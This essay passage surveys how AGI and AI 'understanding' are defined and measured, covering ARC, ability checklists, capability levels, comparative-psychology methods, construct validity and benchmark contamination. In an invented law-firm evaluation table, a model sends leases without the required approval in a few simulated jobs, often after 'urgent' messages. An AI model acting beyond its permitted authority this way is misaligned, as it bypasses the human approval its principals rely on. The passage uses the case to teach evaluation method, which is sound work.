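To test this kind of intelligence, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Melanie Mitchell describes it in a post based on a 2025 lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to cut out the part of the grid inside the largest rectangle. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 of them secret.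 The puzzles rely on basic concepts such as objects, small numbers and symmetry, so that people and machines start with similar relevant knowledge.

An ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved. Soon after the 2024 ARC competition, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a new set of 100 puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. Aguilera Briones (2026) reports in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored only 24% on problems that people solve easily.

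The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions, so it has to work out even the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. With the standard software the organisers use for every model, it scored 62.7%. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. It also used fewer actions than the median person in the organisers' comparison.

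Which score is fairer depends on what counts as the system. A person who lost their notes after every move would probably do worse too, so 99.9% seems to better reflect what someone can do with the product. The lower score is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions. Huxiu also reports that the model invented its own notation to track these environments but could not carry it over to later tasks. If so, the model learns quickly within a task but has to learn again in the next one.

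These percentages don't measure efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the score leaves out the denominator of his formula. Before taking the test, a language model has already trained on a vast amount of text, possibly including many similar puzzles.

A model can also solve a puzzle with a rule its designer never intended. Mitchell and her colleagues gave o3 and two other reasoning models simpler ARC-style puzzles and asked them to state the rule for each. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models received the grids as numbers that stood for colors, such as 8 for light blue, and some of their rules relied on the size of these numbers. Such a rule can work on one puzzle by luck, but it isn't the kind of abstraction ARC is supposed to test.

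### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To measure it, they adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They left out physical and sensory abilities such as touch and smell, and scored ten others, each worth up to 10% of the total.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
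|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about buying pens | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with limited flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
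| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The definition specifies kinds of tasks rather than a fixed list of questions. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also means two graders may give the same model different scores. There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models.

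The total score can hide a complete lack of one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores implies that excellence in one ability can compensate for the absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system could earn nine points for speed while remembering nothing between sessions.

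If we instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, GPT-5's overall score would be zero. That seems too harsh for a system that can translate a letter well without remembering the one it translated yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores. This lets users decide which gaps matter to them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", workarounds such as making up for missing memory by putting a whole project into a very long prompt or letting the model search a database. They consider this inefficient and doubt that it can work for tasks that take weeks. On an ability-based account, though, it shouldn't matter whether an agent reliably recalls last month's decisions from its weights or from a file of notes.

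The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already scored the full 10% for mathematics in 2025. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A system that can do this gets the same mathematics score as GPT-5. The scale has this limit because it is meant to measure how close AI is to human versatility, but the total can therefore stay the same while a system becomes far more capable.

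### Levels of performance and generality

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed sorting AI systems by performance and generality. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled adult, or somewhat better. A "competent" one does at least as well as half of skilled adults, an "expert" one at least as well as 90%, and a "virtuoso" one at least as well as 99%. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems at each level can be narrow or general. A chess program, for example, can be superhuman but narrow.

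The DeepMind researchers' scheme labels a system according to its performance on a wide range of tasks. According to Aguilera Briones, the researchers put the leading language models at "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" best matched most earlier ideas of AGI, and that no public system had reached it.

The label depends on the comparison group. A model might translate Welsh better than 95% of all adults, most of whom know no Welsh, but worse than 60% of professional Welsh translators. The DeepMind scheme specifies skilled adults, but a tester still has to decide who is skilled, which tasks to include and how many of them a system must do well. These choices are difficult when a model is better than any person at one task and worse than a beginner at another. The name of the lowest level, "Emerging AGI", may also lead readers to think that a machine already has some general intelligence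 and will soon have more.

### Whether AI already has human-level intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. They assume that people have general intelligence and judge machines by the kind of evidence we use for people. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

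Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises their three tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four researchers argue that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is unnecessary because few people reach it. The mathematical results of November 2026 bring AI closer to the third tier, although VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and suggested the initial strategies.

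On this definition, general intelligence is expert performance across many fields. People who deny that AI has it often use a more demanding definition, or a different one. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, hold that a system without lasting memory falls short of AGI, even if it performs well in olympiads. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because many readers associate AGI with something more specific, such as a machine that could replace most workers.

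Aguilera Briones examined whether several definitions of AGI support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only a definition based on performance supported the claim. The DeepMind levels, the ten abilities and Chollet's measure did not, and definitions based on economic value required evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose the definitions and scored them himself, so another researcher might get different results.

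Company leaders have also announced AGI without choosing a definition. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither specified a test or a threshold. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) recounts that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term.

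The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) once had legal consequences, because an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on it. The two companies reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. This criterion is easy to check, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

Huxiu argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is evidence that it has not, because its arrival would end the debate. This seems wrong, since people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about what to call it. We should therefore expect the debate to continue whether or not AI has reached a given threshold.

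### Testing machines as psychologists test animals

Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers need better experiments more than harder benchmarks. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine interview, she describes AI as an alien kind of intelligence and recommends studying it with methods developed for babies and animals. Psychologists who study babies and animals can't assume that a correct response has the same cause as it would in a human adult.

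Her main example is Clever Hans, a German horse that became famous in 1904 for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Many experts were convinced, partly because the horse succeeded even when its trainer was absent. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that it failed if it couldn't see the questioner's face, or if the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was responding to tiny, unconscious changes in the questioner's expression when it reached the right number of taps.

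One AI system seemed good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers removed the diagrams, it could still answer the questions, because their wording was associated with the right answers.

Mitchell also recommends varying the test items. She and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", then repeated them with an alphabet in an invented order. People did about as well, but the models did much worse. Those models are now old, so the result supports the method better than it shows what current models can do. Her other principles are to watch for one's own tendency to see human qualities in machines, to investigate how a system gets its answers, to separate competence from performance and to study failures.

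These methods are slow. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later another group suggested that the babies just liked the way the climbing puppet bounced at the top. In 2024, 17 years after the first report, a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Few AI models stay in use for that long, and Mitchell says critics dismiss negative results because AI improves so fast. But removing a diagram takes minutes, and anyone can repeat the same control on newer models.

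*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* points out that comparative psychologists have begun to worry about underrating animals as well as overrating them. Critics of AI may likewise underrate it if they compare it with an idealised human. In Mitchell's puzzle experiment, even people failed to state the intended rule for about 10% of the grids they got right.

### Disagreements that end once someone names the measure

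Some of the arguments about current systems disappear when both sides state what they are measuring.

| Question | Measure that favours "yes" | Measure that favours "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Can GPT-6 Astra master unfamiliar environments? | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it keeps its reasoning between requests | 62.7% with the standard software |
| Can it work alone all day? | About 12 hours of independent work if 50% reliability is enough | About 70 minutes at 80% reliability |
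| Was GPT-5 as capable as an educated adult? | Full marks in mathematics, reading and writing | No marks for storing long-term memories |

The figures on working time come from Huxiu. Two people may read the same chart correctly and disagree about whether the model can do a day's work or barely an hour's, depending on the reliability they require. A reliability of 50% may be enough for a researcher who can easily check the results, but it is not enough for a hospital pharmacy.

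Nguyen contrasts Geoffrey Hinton's belief that language models are intelligent with AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that current systems are not even as smart as a household cat. LeCun's reasons were that they don't understand the world and can't plan or reason well. The disagreement is partly about which abilities to measure, since a cat is better than any chatbot at jumping onto a wall and worse at algebra. But whether a system can plan is a factual question, and the answer may depend on how long the plan has to last. GPT-5 got the one point available for planning in the ten-ability test, where the tasks include fitting three cities into a 14-day trip.

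Running a business requires planning over months. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind with the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. Many new shops lose money under human managers too, so a fair test would give a person a similar shop and the same budget, and compare the accounts.

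## Replacing the words with narrower claims

Researchers and other writers have proposed several procedures for replacing a broad claim with narrower ones that are easier to check. For example, it is hard to settle whether the AI in San Francisco is intelligent enough to run a shop, but anyone who sees the accounts can check that it lost $62,000 in four months.

### Banning the disputed word

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008), an essay on the forum LessWrong, adapts a party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it themselves. In his version, two people who disagree about a word both stop using it and its synonyms. Instead, they describe what they expect to observe, or what they think happens inside the thing they are discussing. If a replacement word causes the same trouble, they stop using that one too.

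In Yudkowsky's example, Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says the tree causes vibrations in the air and Barry says nobody hears it, so they don't disagree. Banning a word can also expose a disagreement. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would expect artificial intelligence within thirty years, but they might turn out to expect very different things if they had to describe it without words like "think".

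McDermott's meaningless label G0034 also replaces a misleading word, but Yudkowsky's procedure requires people to replace the word with a description. Suppose two partners in a law firm disagree about whether a model understands contract law. If they have to avoid "understand", "know" and "grasp", one might say the model will correctly answer most questions about what a lease says, and the other might say it will overlook clauses no court would enforce. Both claims could be true, and the firm can test each of them.

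It can be hard to tell which word to ban. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry doesn't, so their expectations seem to conflict. A commenter pointed out that Albert might mean the poisonous relative of the carrot and Barry the conifer of the same name. Another suggested that the two should design an experiment in enough detail for a third person to carry it out without asking questions. They would probably notice that they meant different plants when they wrote down how to prepare the drink.

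### Plainer descriptions

The 2023 editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* called for removing language that likens AI to humans from papers about AI, while *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care* (2019) recommends only that such terms be used carefully and consistently. *AnthroScore* (2024), which proposes an automatic measure of human-like wording, recommends replacing the statement that a model "struggles" with the statement that its performance is poor in a certain setting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests replacing "the system knows the answer" with "the system's output contains the answer", and "understands queries" with "processes queries".

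Some of these changes are more useful than others. "Performance is poor" prompts the reader to ask for the score. "Processes queries" avoids a false impression by being so general that it describes every search engine, and it gives the reader almost no information.

Human-like words may also narrow what researchers try. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that such words are becoming more common. It accepts that the words are often useful, but links them to questionable assumptions, for instance that a model has to reason in ordinary language or that tests designed for people suit it. Changing a verb would not remove these assumptions. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, concedes that rephrasing may feel awkward at first, but argues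 that people pick up habits of language from one another.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022) recommends that people repeatedly remind themselves how language models work. A later version of the paper clarifies that he objects only to misleading uses of words like "knows", not to the words themselves. He argues that someone who asks a bare language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the text people have written. Knowing that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing a fact about the world. Similarly, Shanahan argues, knowing that "Burundi" usually follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" does not amount to knowing where Burundi is.

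This is a good reason not to infer knowledge from the prediction of words alone. But a model trained to predict may still contain something more, as the Othello network illustrates. Shanahan also thinks that "belief" applies better when a model is part of a larger system with tools, cameras or a robot body. Anyone who uses the word therefore has to make clear which system they mean.

### Five steps from a question to a claim

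Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone can specify a system. The questions about people in the table are theirs.

| Level | What it covers | Question about contract law | Similar question about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A type of system, not a particular one | Do language models understand it? | Do human beings understand language? |
| Trained | One model with fixed weights | Does this version understand it? | Do graduates of a certain language school understand English? |
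| Embedded | That model with tools, documents or a person's instructions | Does it understand it when it can search past cases? | Do graduates understand logic when they have pencil and paper? |
| Distributed | The model and its tools or helpers as one unit | Do the model and a solicitor together understand it? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

Their procedure for judging a claim about understanding has five steps:

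1. Name the system and its level.
2. Name the target, such as the English law on commercial leases.
3. Choose an account of understanding, based on abilities, an internal model or both, and decide whether it also requires a suitable history or experience.
4. Check that the evidence suits this account and is broad enough for the claim. If it isn't, narrow the system or the target.
5. State the claim.

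Step 3 prevents disputes like the one between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode. Chen and colleagues also imagine scientists who disagree about whether a system understands anxiety. One has found features of anxiety inside the network, another cites the system's excellent benchmark scores, and others point to its history or its lack of feelings.

Step 4 usually changes the claim most. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. A high score is good evidence about a graduate because graduates who score well usually also have relevant knowledge, experience and other abilities. GPT-4 had no experience of legal practice, and its score may not have reflected the same ability to handle new cases. The score therefore supports a claim about answering exam questions, but not yet one about understanding the law.

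Even step 1 can be difficult, because many products send each query to one of several models without showing the user which one. The user can then make claims only about the product as a whole.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of construct validity in 445 benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them with a keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini. A team of 29 experts then selected and reviewed the final set.

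| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the 78.2% of benchmarks that came with a definition, nearly half (47.8%) had a contested one, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. These percentages are approximate, because different reviewers of the same paper often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

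Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its developers present it as a way to investigate informal reasoning. But a model also has to read the problem correctly and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the original questions were in their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but that it is less clear what a score indicates about logical reasoning in general.

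The choice of questions also limits what a benchmark measures. Examiners who don't allow calculators choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses such an exam doesn't test how well a model handles awkward numbers.

### One sentence rewritten as five claims

Suppose a vendor tells a law firm that its model "understands contract law". The firm decides to test one version of the model on the English law of commercial leases, using an ability-based account of understanding. The model has access to a database of court decisions but no help from a lawyer. The table gives the results, which are invented.

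| Task | Cases | Score and comparison | Known failure | Inference beyond the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Say who has to pay for a repair | 400 leases chosen at random from this year's files | 96%; trainee solicitors 94% | Often wrong if a page is missing | Similar accuracy on next month's leases |
| 2. Find a clause no court would enforce | 150 leases to which a solicitor added one | 81%; experienced solicitors 88% | Misses clauses that cause trouble only in combination | It will find similar faults that nobody planted |
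| 3. Answer a question before and after one fact changes | 200 pairs, such as notice given on time or a day late | Both answers right in 74%; trainees 83% | Misses changes to dates | Its answers depend on the legally relevant facts |
| 4. Cite cases that support an argument | 300 citations in memos on new questions | 97% real and relevant; trainees 99% | Cites cases that a higher court later overruled | Most citations in similar memos will be sound |
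| 5. Prepare a lease and get approval before sending it | 500 simulated jobs with access to email | Sent 3 without approval (0.6%); previous version 11 (2.2%) | Happens after messages marked "urgent" | It will rarely do this in real work |

The last column needs the most caution. The inference from task 1 is fairly safe because the firm drew the leases at random from its own files. The inference from task 2 is weaker because solicitors can plant only the faults they think of. The two-point lead over trainees in task 1 means very little, because with 400 leases chance could easily move either score by two points.

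A buyer would care most about tasks 1 and 2, because they show how much work the model could take over and which leases still need a second reader. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that more operational language can support procurement and accountability. The firm could write the first row and a minimum score into its vendor contract, and a failure to meet that score would be much easier to prove than a failure to "understand contract law".

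Task 4 would matter to a court because a judge needs to know whether the citations in a particular document are sound. Even with a score of 97%, a document with 20 citations has only a 54% chance of containing no bad ones (0.97^20, assuming errors occur independently), so a lawyer still has to check them all.

A safety evaluator would look first at task 5. Three failures in 500 jobs are compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.1% and 1.7%. Even with no failures in 500 jobs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 60 unapproved leases in 10,000 jobs. Gupta and colleagues point out that claims about behaviour, practical impact and causes need different kinds of evidence. The test shows that the model sometimes sends a lease without approval, but not how much harm this would do or whether the model did it to finish the job sooner.

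The evaluator should also ask how often human staff send leases without approval. Using Bean's data, Gupta and colleagues report that eight of nine safety benchmarks had no human comparison and four of the nine had no definition of what they measured.

### Whether two tests can measure one ability

Anyone who accepts Bridgman's strict view of definitions replaces one vague concept with five exact ones. The results of tasks 1 and 2 can then neither support nor contradict each other, because they measure different concepts. The firm could not even improve task 2, since a better set of planted clauses would define a sixth concept instead of measuring the old one more accurately.

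The firm can avoid this by treating the scores as evidence of an ability that none of them defines. It might introduce an explication, "competent with commercial leases", to help decide which work needs a second reader. It could then revise the tests as it learns which scores predict mistakes in its files.

It would still need a reason to think that the tests belong together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also correlate less strongly with tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. The simplest model of this is

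score on a test = λ × shared ability + error

where λ is how strongly the test depends on the ability. If several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, for example, their scores should have a part in common that their separate errors don't explain.

Language models make the second requirement hard to meet, because more computing power in training tends to raise scores on almost everything. Suppose two lease tests have a correlation of 0.80 across many models, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with the amount of computing. The correlation that remains once we allow for computing is

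(0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.28

so most of the apparent agreement would reflect the scale of training, not a special ability with leases.

Agreement is also more convincing when the methods differ. Two multiple-choice tests may share a weakness, such as wrong options that are easy to spot. A multiple-choice test and a drafted memo are less likely to share one. Intervening inside the network would add a different kind of evidence.

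### Training for the test

Goodhart's law applies to any published test. Bean and colleagues think test items are likely to get into training data even when developers act in good faith. Developers also keep the techniques that raise scores on popular benchmarks, so over time their methods come to suit those benchmarks. Bean and colleagues recommend checking for contamination and keeping some items secret, and mention generating new items automatically.

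This does less damage to a narrow claim than to a broad one. If the vendor trains its model on the firm's old leases until it reads new ones almost perfectly, the firm gets what it wanted. That wouldn't show that the model had also become better at employment contracts, but many people would conclude that it had if the benchmark were called "legal understanding".

### Cases nobody has tested

The most serious objection to narrow claims is that we can't tell from them what to expect in new situations. Suppose the firm receives a lease with handwritten changes in the margin. None of the five claims covers it. But if a partner says that a new colleague understands contract law, the others can roughly predict how that colleague will handle handwritten changes and hundreds of other complications. People use the broad word largely because it is informative in this way.

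The word "understanding" is informative about people because their abilities come in familiar combinations. Models' abilities often don't, so calling one of them "understanding" lets us make many predictions about it but doesn't make those predictions reliable. Nguyen observes that deep learning has regularities, such as better performance with more computation, but that they usually hold only in closely related settings. The theory of gravity, by contrast, applies both to objects on Earth and to the Moon's orbit.

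The firm still has to deal with the handwritten lease. It could test the model on 30 similar ones or have a solicitor read this one. Looking inside the system would be enough for a program as simple as EQUATION, but nobody can yet inspect how a language model handles contract law in a comparable way.

### When the broad word predicts better

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave what is probably the best argument for keeping words like "believes" and "wants". He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts his example of a chess program. Assuming that the program "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that a bishop is under threat is a much more practical way to predict its next move than working it out from the code. The words are justified because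 they help us predict the move, and we can use them without assuming anything about the program's real nature.

Shanahan thinks this way of talking is usually harmless. People who say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed don't then tell it to try harder. He is more worried about language models, because telling one to "think step by step" can improve its answers, which makes it very tempting to see the model as human-like. A defender of Dennett could reply that the instruction's success supports the intentional stance, since treating the model like a person led to a correct prediction.

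The simulated lease jobs show how to test such a description. "The model chooses each token according to probabilities" is true of all 500 jobs, so it doesn't help predict the three failures. "The model believes that an urgent message from the client counts as approval" predicts that the model will wait if the evaluator deletes the message or adds a sentence saying that a partner still has to approve the lease. If neither change makes a difference, the evaluator should drop the description. If both do, the firm has learned something it can use in cases outside the test.

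A thermostat doesn't need this treatment. "It believes the room is too cold" predicts nothing that "it switches on below 20 degrees" doesn't.

One successful prediction doesn't justify expecting everything else we would expect of a person with the same belief. Shanahan accepts the casual remark that a simple chatbot "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but he argues that even under the intentional stance we can't say it knew a person was asking. An evaluator who reports that a model "believed" it had approval should therefore list the changes that made it wait, so that readers don't assume it also knew why approval mattered.
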